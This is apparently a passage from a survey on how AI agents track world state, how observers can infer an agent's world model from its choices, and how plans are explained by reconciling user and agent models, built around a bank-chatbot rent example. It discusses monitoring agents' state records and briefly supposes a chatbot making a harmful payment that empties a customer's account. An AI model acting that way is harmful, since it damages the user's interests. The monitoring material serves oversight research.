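In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to newer models working as coding agents. They wrote several request histories that end in the same requirements. In one task, the code must raise an error if a required password is missing, but not if an optional one is. One history gives this requirement directly, while another starts with a request for the old behaviour, which a later request replaces. The agent sees the whole history before it starts work on a fresh copy of the code.

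Across five tasks and 14 combinations of model and agent software, agents succeeded 78.8% of the time on the direct request and an average of 78.7% of the time on four equivalent histories. However, in 35 of 100 sets of runs where the agent succeeded on the direct request, it failed on at least one of the four equivalent histories.

This doesn't show that the history caused the failures. If each run independently had a 79% chance of success, about 61% of the sets would include at least one failure in four further runs. Real success rates differ between tasks and agents, which lowers that figure, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat the direct request within each set to measure the random variation. The history that only repeated the requirements also produced the most failures, 19. A same-state test therefore needs several runs of each history, to compare differences between histories with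 differences between identical runs.

### World-model collapse

Neither test shows when during a run an agent loses track of the world. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, measured this by giving an agent an explicit record of the state. At each step, one model call reads the record and chooses an action, and another updates the record from the result. A third call checks the action but cannot block it. A simulator holds the true state, so Song and Cai could compare the agent's record with it after every step.

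The tests used three simulated environments. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In GraphNav, it finds its way through rooms whose doors may need keys or switches. In ToolDAG, it calls tools that need the outputs of earlier calls. The tests varied the state size, which is roughly how many things the agent must track, and the state dependency, which is how many conditions an action depends on.

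In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at size 5 and in none at size 20 or above. A finer scan placed the boundary at about 14. The other environments also had a region of reliable success and a region of complete failure, but dependency mattered more in GraphNav, and failure began at smaller sizes in ToolDAG.

Song and Cai compare the sharp fall to a phase transition, like water boiling, and argue that gradually accumulating errors would have caused a smooth decline. But a steep fall in task success doesn't require a sudden change in the agent. If a task needs 40 correct steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 67% of tasks, and one that does so 95% of the time completes 13%. Song and Cai also chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests partly because a pilot had shown a large drop there.

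The order in which the record and the agent's actions fail is more useful for monitoring. Song and Cai counted the record as failed when its average agreement with the true state over a short window fell below one half. They analysed 447 collapsed runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini near the boundary. The record failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and environment, and at the same step in most of the others. The median lead was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in StatefulPuzzle, average agreement was 84% three steps before the invalid action, then 68%, 51% and, at the action itself, 39%.

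Both models are small and have been superseded. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later, but their estimates support this only weakly. They put the boundary at 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, so GPT-4o mini reached it later than the larger GPT-4o.

The number of steps alone is less of an obstacle for models that reason. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a task models could keep executing correctly, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100. Models without reasoning became less accurate after seeing their own earlier errors, but recent reasoning models did not.

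### Frontier models

Current models track some types of change better than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) distinguishes four types: setting a value once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it relative to its current value, and swapping it with another. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when values were only set or overwritten. With relative changes and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

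Every action in the rent example sets facts to fixed values, which makes them easier to track. A real account balance is harder to track because each payment changes it relative to its previous value. A bank could make the chatbot's task easier by having each tool return the new balance rather than only the amount paid.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models can keep a whole simulated world running. In the maintenance part, a model receives a story in instalments and must carry out its events through tools that change an explicit world state. Suppose a courier brings a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate. A model that opens the gate but leaves out the handover reaches the right final state through an impossible sequence of events. The benchmark therefore scores completed events separately from the relations between them, such as cause and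 order.

Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest, with 0.81 for events and 0.74 for relations, while GPT 5.6 Luna scored 0.73 and 0.54. The average pass rate for causal relations across eight models fell from 0.68 in the easiest version to 0.36 in the hardest. The hardest version supplies only a map, and the model must construct the objects and rules, so poor tracking does not explain the whole decline. A language model judged whether events had happened and may have made mistakes.

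In the prediction part, a program compared the changes each model predicted with those that occurred. When the models had only brief descriptions of the rules and received no feedback, their average F1 fell from 0.27 at the start of a run to 0.04 at the end. When they received the true state after every action, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. No model scored above 0.23 when predicting 48 time units ahead. Explaining an agent's action by a distant consequence is therefore risky, since the agent may not have foreseen it.

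Agents that operate a computer through screenshots face another difficulty, because two screens can look almost identical even when a file has been saved in only one of them. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) asked models from eight families to put three screenshots from one recording in order. The best model got the exact order 65.1% of the time. Pillai and colleagues also warn that an agent can misread an intermediate state and still complete the task, if the mistake happens not to matter.

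### A check for logged runs

With a planning model of the task, a developer can check for these errors as follows.

1. List every fact that an action or a candidate goal mentions. For the rent example, this means all five.
2. Log the true values before and after each action, taking them from the bank's own systems. Replaying the actions in the planning model is a poorer substitute, because it repeats any error in that model.
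3. Have the agent write down its own value for each fact before it acts, with "unknown" as an option, and the changes that it expects. Keep the reasoning from the same step.
4. Compare the agent's values with the true ones, and the expected changes with the actual ones. Do this fact by fact, because an overall score can hide the one error that matters.
5. Before deployment, run the same-state and different-state tests, including rare events such as a declined card, and repeat each history several times.

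An agent's record of the world must be up to date. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small Qwen models archive unlocked files while announcements reported that a file's lock had changed, without giving the new setting. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, it almost always reported a lock's setting correctly if nothing had changed since the last explicit report, but it tended to give the outdated setting after an odd number of changes. Old notes could also lead it to act wrongly. If a note said "unlocked" and the lock then changed, the model without fresh reasoning moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers had removed its notes.

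Reasoning written just before the action was a better guide to what the model would do. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it acted on its own reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for an otherwise identical history in which the file was unlocked, the model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. They also found that the model relied on different parts of the prompt to answer a question about the lock and to choose an action. Asking the agent a separate question may therefore not reveal the state it is acting on.

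Asking for a record may also change how the agent behaves. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that agents without step-by-step reasoning did better with an unverified ledger they wrote themselves than with an accurate checklist. A bank that tests its chatbot with such a record should therefore also use one in deployment.

When the chatbot's record differs from the true state, the observer can run goal recognition from both. Suppose the card is already linked, but the record contains only funds-in-checking and verified. The chatbot calls link-card again. From the true state, the call is a wasted step whether the goal is A (rent paid, funds kept), B (rent paid) or C (limit raised). With equal priors, each goal keeps a probability of one third. From the recorded state, A requires the call and the other two don't, so A rises to 0.65 and B and C fall to 0.17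 each. The repeated call is evidence for A only if the chatbot acted on its record.

A tester can check this by restarting the run just before the call, with the true state added to the prompt. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents that had held on to wrong beliefs despite new observations succeeded markedly more often after this kind of correction. If the chatbot now schedules the payment instead of linking the card, the error in its record probably caused the original call. If it links the card anyway, the result is inconclusive, because agents sometimes ignore a correct description of the state or act against a correct belief, as Okcu and colleagues found.

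If the two calculations favour different goals and a restart doesn't resolve the disagreement, the observer should stop relying on the inferred goal. The last usable estimate is then the one made before the record went wrong. If there is no record, an invalid action is a late warning, and the few actions before it are also suspect. Trial runs in which the developer has set the goal are needed to determine how much disagreement is tolerable. Song and Cai timed record failures only in collapsed runs, so their results don't show how often an alarm based on the record would go off in runs that succeed.

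## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Comparing an agent's record with the true state shows whether the agent knows the current facts, but it reveals less about what the agent expects its actions to do, such as how often it expects the bank to decline a card. Richens and colleagues show that an observer can infer these unwritten expectations from a capable agent's choices, without access to its weights or activations. The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, notes which one it pursues, and repeats this with different goals.

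### The either-or procedure

The rent example is deterministic, so assume instead that rent is due every month and the bank approves each scheduled card payment with a fixed probability p. The observer picks a number k and gives the chatbot a goal it can pursue in two ways. The chatbot can begin with link-card and then get at most k approvals in five attempts, or begin with verify-identity and then get more than k. The customer is already verified and has a card linked, so the first action only shows which option the chatbot has chosen, and the observer can stop the run after that step.

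If p is 0.8, the two options have these chances of success:

| k | At most k approvals | More than k approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 |

An optimal agent chooses "more than k" until k reaches 4 and then switches. An optimal agent switches at 4 only if p is between 0.69 and 0.87, so an observer who doesn't know p can infer this range from the switch. The algorithm estimates p as (k − ½)/N, where N is the number of attempts, which gives 0.7.

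This covers one transition, meaning a combination of a state, an action and a resulting state. Repeating the procedure for every transition gives the whole model. The rent example has 12 reachable states and five actions, so there are at most 720 transitions to test. A task with 30 facts can have over a billion states, so in practice an observer would have to test only the few transitions that matter.

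### The theorem and its error bound

The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each attempt adds two sub-goals. The first is to return to the right state and take the action, and the second is for the action to have the specified result. The opening action adds one more, so a goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1. For example, a goal with five attempts has depth 11.

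An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to some depth n, is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54% of the time where 60% is possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 11 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, even if the agent often fails. The proof uses the fact that the number of approvals follows a binomial distribution. An optimal agent switches at the median, which is never more than one away from NP. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two options have similar chances. In the example above, a failure rate of 0.1 widens the range for p only slightly, to 0.67–0.88.

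An observer cannot recover probabilities from an agent that is competent only at immediate goals. If such a chatbot pays from checking when told to get the rent paid in one step, this shows only that the checking payment is at least as likely to work as the card payment. The chances could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same chance of producing the desired result. Any choice is then optimal, whatever that chance is, so even perfect one-step choices are compatible with every probability from 0 to 1. Longer goals are informative because the observer can measure the probability against the count k.

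Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. After the agent had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.032 at depth 100. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the method seems to tolerate uneven competence. However, this agent was a planner with an explicit learned model, and it chose between options by making the same comparison that the algorithm assumes. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent known to have one, but results might be quite different for an agent that chooses in some other way.

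When the agent had learned from only 500 steps, the error stayed at about 0.155 even at depth 600. The agent's own model was inaccurate, and using deeper goals could only recover that model more precisely.

For alignment, the agent's own model is often the one that matters. If the chatbot wrongly expects the bank to decline most card payments, that belief explains why it empties the checking account. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers the agent's subjective model, with the same bound, if the agent's behavior is close to optimal according to that model. The agent then needs to act consistently with its beliefs rather than perform well in the real world. Okcu and colleagues found a sizeable gap between belief and action in GPT-OSS-20B.

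### Certifying one transition at a time

Competence at every goal up to a given depth is a strong requirement. An agent that falls 5% short of the best possible performance on one goal falls 14% short on a goal that requires the same thing three times in a row. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent that acts deterministically on the current state alone will exceed any given failure rate below 1 once goals are deep enough. They therefore require competence only on goals about a single transition, such as the approval of a card payment.

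Their goals ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

In the theorem, "goal depth" means the number of attempts, N, in this formula, but the proof uses goals of depth 2N + 1. Using 11 as the stated goal depth in both formulas, with δ = 0.1, gives bounds of 0.24 for Richens and colleagues and 0.08 for Lu and colleagues when P is 0.5, and 0.047 and 0.053 respectively when P is 0.01. But the figures for Lu and colleagues apply to goals of depth 23, so the table compares the bounds at equal depth.

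| Goal depth | True probability | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.105 |
| 23 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The single-transition bound is tighter when the outcome has an even chance and looser when the outcome is rare. The two failure rates also cover different sets of goals, so the same agent might have a failure rate of 0.1 on the goals about card approvals and close to 1 over all goals of that depth. Lu and colleagues report that their bound was about 15 times closer to the actual error at n = 100, but they appear to have compared 100 attempts with a depth of 100. With 100 attempts in both formulas, P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.01, their bound is 0.008 and the other is 0.050, so theirs is still clearly tighter.

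Neither bound is tight enough to estimate the probability of a rare disaster accurately. At depth 11, even the smaller bound is nearly five times the true probability of 0.01. For example, a card payment might lock the customer's account 1% of the time. Over five attempts, an optimal agent prefers "no lockouts" to "at least one" for any lockout probability up to 0.13. A chatbot therefore makes the same choices whether it estimates the lockout rate at zero, the true 1%, or 12%. Distinguishing 1% from zero takes 69 attempts, the smallest number for which at least one lockout is more likely than none.

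The certification algorithm also needs the true probability as an input. Each choice between r and r + 1 successes implies an upper or lower limit on P, and the algorithm certifies the transition only if the true value lies within all these limits. A certified estimate is therefore accurate largely because the algorithm has already checked it against the true value. A bank could use the algorithm in a test system with known approval rates to find out where its chatbot's expectations are right, but couldn't use it to learn an unknown rate from the chatbot.

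In a grid world with 20 states, Lu and colleagues certified 29.2% of the transitions they tested at a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 attempts, and 7.3% at a failure rate of 0.01. In a maze with 625 positions, they also placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper.

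They make no claim about uncertified transitions, since poor performance there could come from bad planning or from a wrong model. If an agent performs badly enough on a set of goals, any model that makes its behaviour look competent must differ from the real environment. An observer who fits a model to such behaviour might recover a false belief the agent really holds, or might invent one to explain a planning error.

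### The assumptions and language agents

The original theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent sees the full state, and that it always makes the same choice in the same situation. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Language agents usually violate all of these assumptions. They create files that were not in any predefined list of states, they learn an account's balance only by querying it, and they normally sample their outputs at random.

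The procedure requires every state to be reachable from every other, because the agent must return to the same state for each new attempt. This rules out irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending an email. The original rent example doesn't meet this requirement, since no action puts money back into the checking account. With only one attempt, the either-or choice can show at most whether an outcome is more or less likely than not. The observer could ask about five separate test accounts, but would have to assume that they all behave alike, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Irreversible actions are therefore the hardest to test this way, even though their consequences are the ones an agent most needs to understand.

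*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions of deterministic choice and full observation. Agents may choose randomly, but their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options already achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the error bound much weaker. For P = 0.5, five attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.59, which is worse than always guessing 0.5. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 68 attempts. The observer must also repeat each question enough times to see which option the agent chooses more often.

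The extension to partial observation is less useful than it sounds, because it relies on goals that refer to the true state and set no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the attempts such a goal requires, even if it can't see where it is, so its only real decision is its first. A bank's chatbot can't use this strategy, since it can't act at random in a customer's account until the right conditions arise. Cifuentes points out that a randomly moving agent could achieve its goal without knowing it, that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if delay were penalized.

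For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Many sequences of results satisfy "at most three approvals in five", whereas the simpler goals let the agent choose between only two sequences, such as seven approvals in a row or one refusal. If the probability of approval, p, is 0.8, an optimal agent prefers seven approvals to one refusal (0.210 against 0.200) but prefers one refusal to eight approvals (0.200 against 0.168). These two choices show that p is between 0.797 and 0.812. The environment must still be finite, with fixed probabilities and every state reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible actions.

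The procedure also requires the chatbot to give "at most k approvals" and "more than k" equal weight, and the proofs don't address whether a language agent will do so. A model trained to be helpful may prefer the option with more successful payments, which would lead the observer to overestimate the approval rate. Asking about refusals instead of approvals could help to detect this bias. The chatbot may also favour whichever option comes first, as GPT-4o did with lists of candidate goals. Swapping the order and the opening actions would expose that bias.

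### Has anyone tried it on a language agent?

No one appears to have published a case of extracting transition probabilities from a language agent in this way. The closest work, *EVOKE* (2026), changes the goal while holding the situation fixed, but does so for training. It executes the available actions from a given state, assesses the results under several goals, and trains the language model to rank the actions correctly for each goal. The reasoning is similar to that of Richens and colleagues. An action has the same effects under every goal, but its value depends on the goal, so an agent that ranks actions well under many goals needs to use knowledge of their effects. However, the method improves the agent without producing a readable model.

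Asking the agent to describe its world model is simpler. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) prompts an agent to list the patterns it relies on and the questions it can't yet answer, then uses recorded transitions to correct the patterns and answer the questions. What the agent states may differ from what guides its actions, although the best models' stated probabilities were a good guide in Smolin and Wilder's tests of single decisions.

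A first trial could combine the two approaches. A bank could build a test system, set the card approval rate, and give the chatbot a log of past payments from which to learn the rate. It could then ask the chatbot for the rate directly and also infer it from either-or choices. If the two estimates agreed at several approval rates, either would be a reasonable guide to the chatbot's expectations. If they disagreed, the test wouldn't show whether the stated rate was wrong or the chatbot had mishandled the arithmetic of the choices.

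### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Even a perfectly extracted world model would not always predict what an agent does after its environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the known setting and picks the decision with the highest expected value. The observer sees every decision and its results, but not the agent's world model.

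Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Some patients have good blood pressure and others don't, and the results so far are these:

| Treatment | Good blood pressure, recovers | Good blood pressure, doesn't recover | Poor blood pressure, recovers | Poor blood pressure, doesn't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

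Suppose treatment B cures 60% of patients and treatment A cures 40%, so the AI chooses B. Now every patient also takes a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. For the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway, nothing changes, and B cures all of them while A cures half. The outcome for the other 60% is harder to predict, because nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good, and they may differ from the first group in other ways, such as fitness.

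A could therefore cure 20% to 80% of all patients, and B 40% to 100%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit the table exactly. In one, A now cures 20% and B 80%, so the AI keeps choosing B. In the other, A cures 80% and B only 40%, so it switches to A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has. Extracting its transition probabilities wouldn't help, because the two models agree on all of them.

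The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. If more than two thirds of the patients had started with good blood pressure, and cure rates within that group were unchanged, B's worst case would have been better than A's best case, so the observer could have ruled out A. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new conditions were already common in the old setting.

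Weaker assumptions about the agent make prediction harder. In the original case, B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.4, and A's advantage over B as low as −0.8. If the agent's picture of the known setting may be off by up to 0.1, these limits fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent instead pursues its own notion of recovery, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the agent learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

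Observing an agent in several settings narrows the range of world models that could explain its choices, particularly if someone has deliberately set the relevant conditions in some of those settings. A bank that plans to change its card rules should therefore run its chatbot under the new rules in a test system, since years of logs under the old rules may not be enough to predict what the chatbot will do.

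## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model

An agent can plan well from accurate beliefs and still surprise a user who is wrong about the task. Model reconciliation attributes the surprise to differences between the agent's planning model and the user's, and searches for the fewest corrections to the user's model that would remove the surprise.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the standard definition. The inputs are the agent's model M, the user model U and a plan π that is optimal in M. An explanation is a set of corrections E that makes π optimal for the user as well:

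cost of π in U + E = lowest cost of any plan in U + E.

Each correction changes one item in the user's model, such as a fact in the initial state, a part of the goal or a precondition of an action. It must bring the user's model closer to the agent's, either by adding an item that the agent's model contains or by deleting one that the agent's model lacks.

### Three false beliefs about the bank

Suppose the goal is to pay the rent and keep the funds, and the chatbot announces a three-step plan: verify-identity, link-card, schedule-card-payment. The user wrongly believes that the card is already linked and that neither linking a card nor raising the limit requires verification, so the first two steps look pointless to them.

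| Corrections given | Cheapest plan in the user's model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | schedule-card-payment | 1 |
| no card is linked | link-card, schedule-card-payment | 2 |
| linking needs verification | schedule-card-payment | 1 |
| both of these | verify-identity, link-card, schedule-card-payment | 3 |

If the user learns only that no card is linked, linking one makes sense but verification still looks unnecessary. Learning only that linking needs verification changes nothing, because a user who thinks the card is already linked has no reason to link it. The chatbot's plan becomes optimal only after both corrections. Adding the correction about the credit limit to any row changes neither the plan nor its cost, since raise-limit does nothing for this goal. The smallest explanation is therefore that no card is linked and that the bank links cards only for verified customers.

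### Complete, minimal and monotonic explanations

An explanation is complete if it makes the plan optimal in the corrected user model. Listing every difference between the models always achieves this, but in the rent example it would include the irrelevant rule about credit limits. Listing only the differences in the actions that the plan uses is shorter but can fail. In the same example, it would include the rule about linking cards but leave out the missing card, because that is a fact about the initial state. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of differences that is still complete.

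A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else that is true. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The user knows neither requirement and thinks that lowering the torso takes a separate action. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, and the user thinks tucking the arm is unnecessary. Once the user is told that moving requires a tucked arm, the plan seems optimal. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to lack a step for lowering it.

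A monotonic explanation remains complete whatever further corrections follow. The smallest one for the robot is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. This leaves out the requirement that made up the shorter explanation, so a monotonic explanation doesn't always contain a minimal one. In the rent example, the two corrections already form a monotonic explanation, because the only remaining difference concerns the credit limit.

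A plan can also have several smallest explanations, since two corrections may justify the same step equally well. In earlier work by the same group, people preferred explanations about the effects of actions.

### Finding the smallest set

The basic algorithm starts from the user model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first. For each set, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan in the corrected model and compares its cost with that of the agent's plan. The first set that makes the two costs equal is a minimally complete explanation. To save time, the algorithm first tries corrections that are relevant to the agent's plan or to the plan the user currently expects, so it would leave raise-limit until last.

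The search for a monotonic explanation instead starts from the agent's model and reintroduces the user's errors. It looks for the largest set in which no combination of errors spoils the plan. The explanation consists of the remaining differences. Once a set of errors spoils the plan, the algorithm can skip every larger set that contains it. In four Blocksworld problems with ten differences each, it examined only 32 to 128 of the 1,024 possible models.

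The explanations become much shorter in some tasks than in others. Sreedharan and colleagues made user models by deleting random preconditions and effects from standard domains. In Rover, one or two corrections out of ten were enough, but in Logistics the explanation had to include four or all five of the differences. The search also slows quickly as differences accumulate. On one Blocksworld problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

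Much of that time goes into computing optimal plans. A faster version replaces this step with three checks: the plan must work in the corrected model, the corrections must have lowered its cost or made the user's expected plan fail, and every action must supply something that a later action or the goal needs. These checks give the right answer in the rent example. With only the correction about the missing card, verify-identity still supplies nothing that link-card needs, so the third check fails. But the checks don't guarantee that the plan is optimal, and in two of four Logistics problems they accepted three corrections where five were necessary.

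Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, prove that the problem is inherently hard. They assume that every action costs 1 and ask whether there is an explanation with exactly k corrections. This is like a game with two moves. The first player picks k corrections, and the second searches the corrected model for a plan shorter than the agent's. An explanation exists if the first player can pick corrections under which the agent's plan still works and no shorter plan exists.

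Problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. The first level, NP, contains problems that only require finding a single choice that is easy to check once found. The proof shows that the reconciliation problem is complete for the second level, meaning that it belongs to that level and every other problem there can be translated into it. If some widely held assumptions about these classes are true, finding the smallest explanation is harder than finding a plan of a given length, but easier than planning with no limit on length. These results describe the worst case. A bank whose customers tend to have the same three or four misconceptions could compute the explanations in advance.

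### What people make of the corrections

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea in two studies with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. A disaster had blocked some corridors and opened others, so the robot's map differed from its commander's.

In the first study, students played the robot and justified 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants were told only to show that the route was correct and optimal, and most of them marked every difference. Another 10 were also asked to use as little information as possible, and most of them produced minimally complete explanations. Participants agreed more readily that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the costs of routes. Because the instructions told participants to mark changes on the map, the study can't show that people would choose this kind of explanation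 unprompted.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. They also distinguished between explanations that proved a route optimal and explanations that only proved it workable. The analysis left out participants who hadn't asked, so it doesn't show how much the explanations improved people's judgement.

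The theory predicts that users want an explanation exactly when the plan is not optimal in their own model. But participants didn't ask for one in about 40% of those cases, and they did ask about a third of the time when the route was optimal on their map. People are not optimal planners, so they may miss a shortcut in their own model or doubt a plan because they can't easily check it.

Knowing why the agent did something also doesn't tell a user how to get a different result. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) compared reconciliation with "excuses", which describe a change to the task that would have made the user's expected plan the best one. In the rent example, an excuse would be that if the customer had linked a card beforehand, one step would have been enough. Ninety people watched videos of a robot arm sorting blocks and read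 an explanation, an excuse or a combination of the two. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| | Explanation | Excuse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant knew how to get the desired behaviour from the robot | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| The answer was clear | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Trust in the robot | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The combination scored significantly higher than either part on the first question. It scored significantly higher on clarity than the excuse, but not than the other part, and trust scores did not differ significantly. These results reflect only people's impressions, since participants did not have to get the robot to do anything.

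### Choosing the plan the user expects

An agent can avoid having to explain itself by doing what the user expects, which planning researchers call explicable planning. In a simple version, the agent picks the optimal plan among those that work in both its own model and the user's. In a stricter version, it looks for a plan as close as possible to optimal in the user's model.

Plans that need fewer corrections to the user's model are usually worse. In the search-and-rescue maps, Chakraborti and colleagues report that the robot's optimal routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that were optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise routes, known as balanced plans, had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

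Sometimes the plan the user expects can't be carried out. The user with three false beliefs expects the chatbot to schedule a card payment immediately, but the bank would refuse because no card is linked, so the chatbot has to explain why it can't do that.

Suppose instead that the stated goal is only to get the rent paid, and that the user's one error is thinking the chatbot can't use the checking account. The chatbot can pay from checking at a cost of 1 and explain that it has access, or pay by card, as the user expects, at a cost of 3 and explain nothing. If the explanation has a cost below 2, paying from checking and explaining has the lower total cost.

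*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) turns this comparison into an ordinary planning problem by treating explanations as actions. The planner keeps two versions of the state, the real one and the one the user believes. An action such as link-card changes both, and the planner may use it only if it is possible in both. An action such as explain-checking-access changes only what the user believes. Explanations have costs like any other action, so the planner can choose what to do and what to say in a single search.

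In one demonstration, a robot had to make two corrections to its commander's map to explain the optimal route through a damaged building. When an explanation cost 1 and an ordinary move cost 10, the robot took that route and gave both corrections. When an explanation cost 100, it took a longer route through a door that the commander believed was locked. It then had to explain only one blocked corridor, because the commander would see the door open and infer that it was unlocked.

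Watching the chatbot act can't replace every explanation. A user who sees it verify the customer and then link a card learns that this sequence works, but not that linking would have failed without verification. The basic version of the framework ensures that the plan works in the user's corrected model, but not that it is optimal there. To ensure that, the planner must run an extra test on each finished plan. Even with this test, it solved 39 of 75 benchmark problems within the time limit, while an older method that searched through models solved 22.

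For alignment, the expected plan has an advantage that these costs don't measure. In Sikes and Sreedharan's original story of the chatbot and the overdraft, the user expected a card payment and never said that the money should stay in the account. Following the expected plan would have protected the money anyway, whereas reconciliation would have justified the harmful payment. With rent-paid as the only goal, paying from checking is optimal whether or not the user knows that it empties the account, so even a monotonic explanation can leave that effect out. The user has to correct the agent about the goal itself. But an agent that always does what the user expects leaves the user's errors in place, and they may cause trouble in the next task.

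### Estimating what the user believes

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the user's model exactly. If there are several candidate models, a method from Sreedharan and colleagues can compute one set of corrections that works for all of them, though it may tell users things they already know. The agent can instead ask the user first. If a customer confirms that no card is on file, the agent only needs to explain the rule about verification.

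Vasileiou and Yeoh point out in *PLEASE* that if an agent's estimate of the user's model contains only what the agent is sure the user knows, it will be almost empty and the explanations will be too long. Adding guesses may lead to explanations that make no sense to the user. Their system also uses a list of terms the user understands, and combines statements to remove terms that aren't on the list. For example, "linking a card requires verified status" and "only an identity check gives verified status" become "linking a card requires an identity check".

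In a test of this, 120 people read a robot's explanation in which Greek letters replaced some of the terms. Each participant knew the meaning of one, two or three letters. Half received an explanation that used only the letters they knew, and the other half received the standard one. Participants then rated how much the explanation helped them understand the robot's decision. The average ratings out of 5 for the tailored and standard explanations were 3.90 and 2.65 with one known letter, 4.45 and 2.60 with two, and 3.60 and 2.70 with three. A difference in this direction was to be expected, because the standard explanation contained letters its readers couldn't interpret. The study measured how well people thought they understood the decision, but didn't test their understanding.

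Language models make it possible to estimate the user's beliefs from conversation. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes a system in which neither the robot nor the person has to be right at the start. A conversation begins when the person interrupts or does something that the robot's model, written in PDDL, didn't predict. A language model then works out which side lacks which fact. If it is the robot, another call to a language model updates the robot's model. If it is the person, the robot states the missing fact and asks the person to repeat it. The system has no results so far. In the proposed experiment, a person and a robot would prepare a dinner party, and the researchers would count how many facts separate the two models after each exchange.

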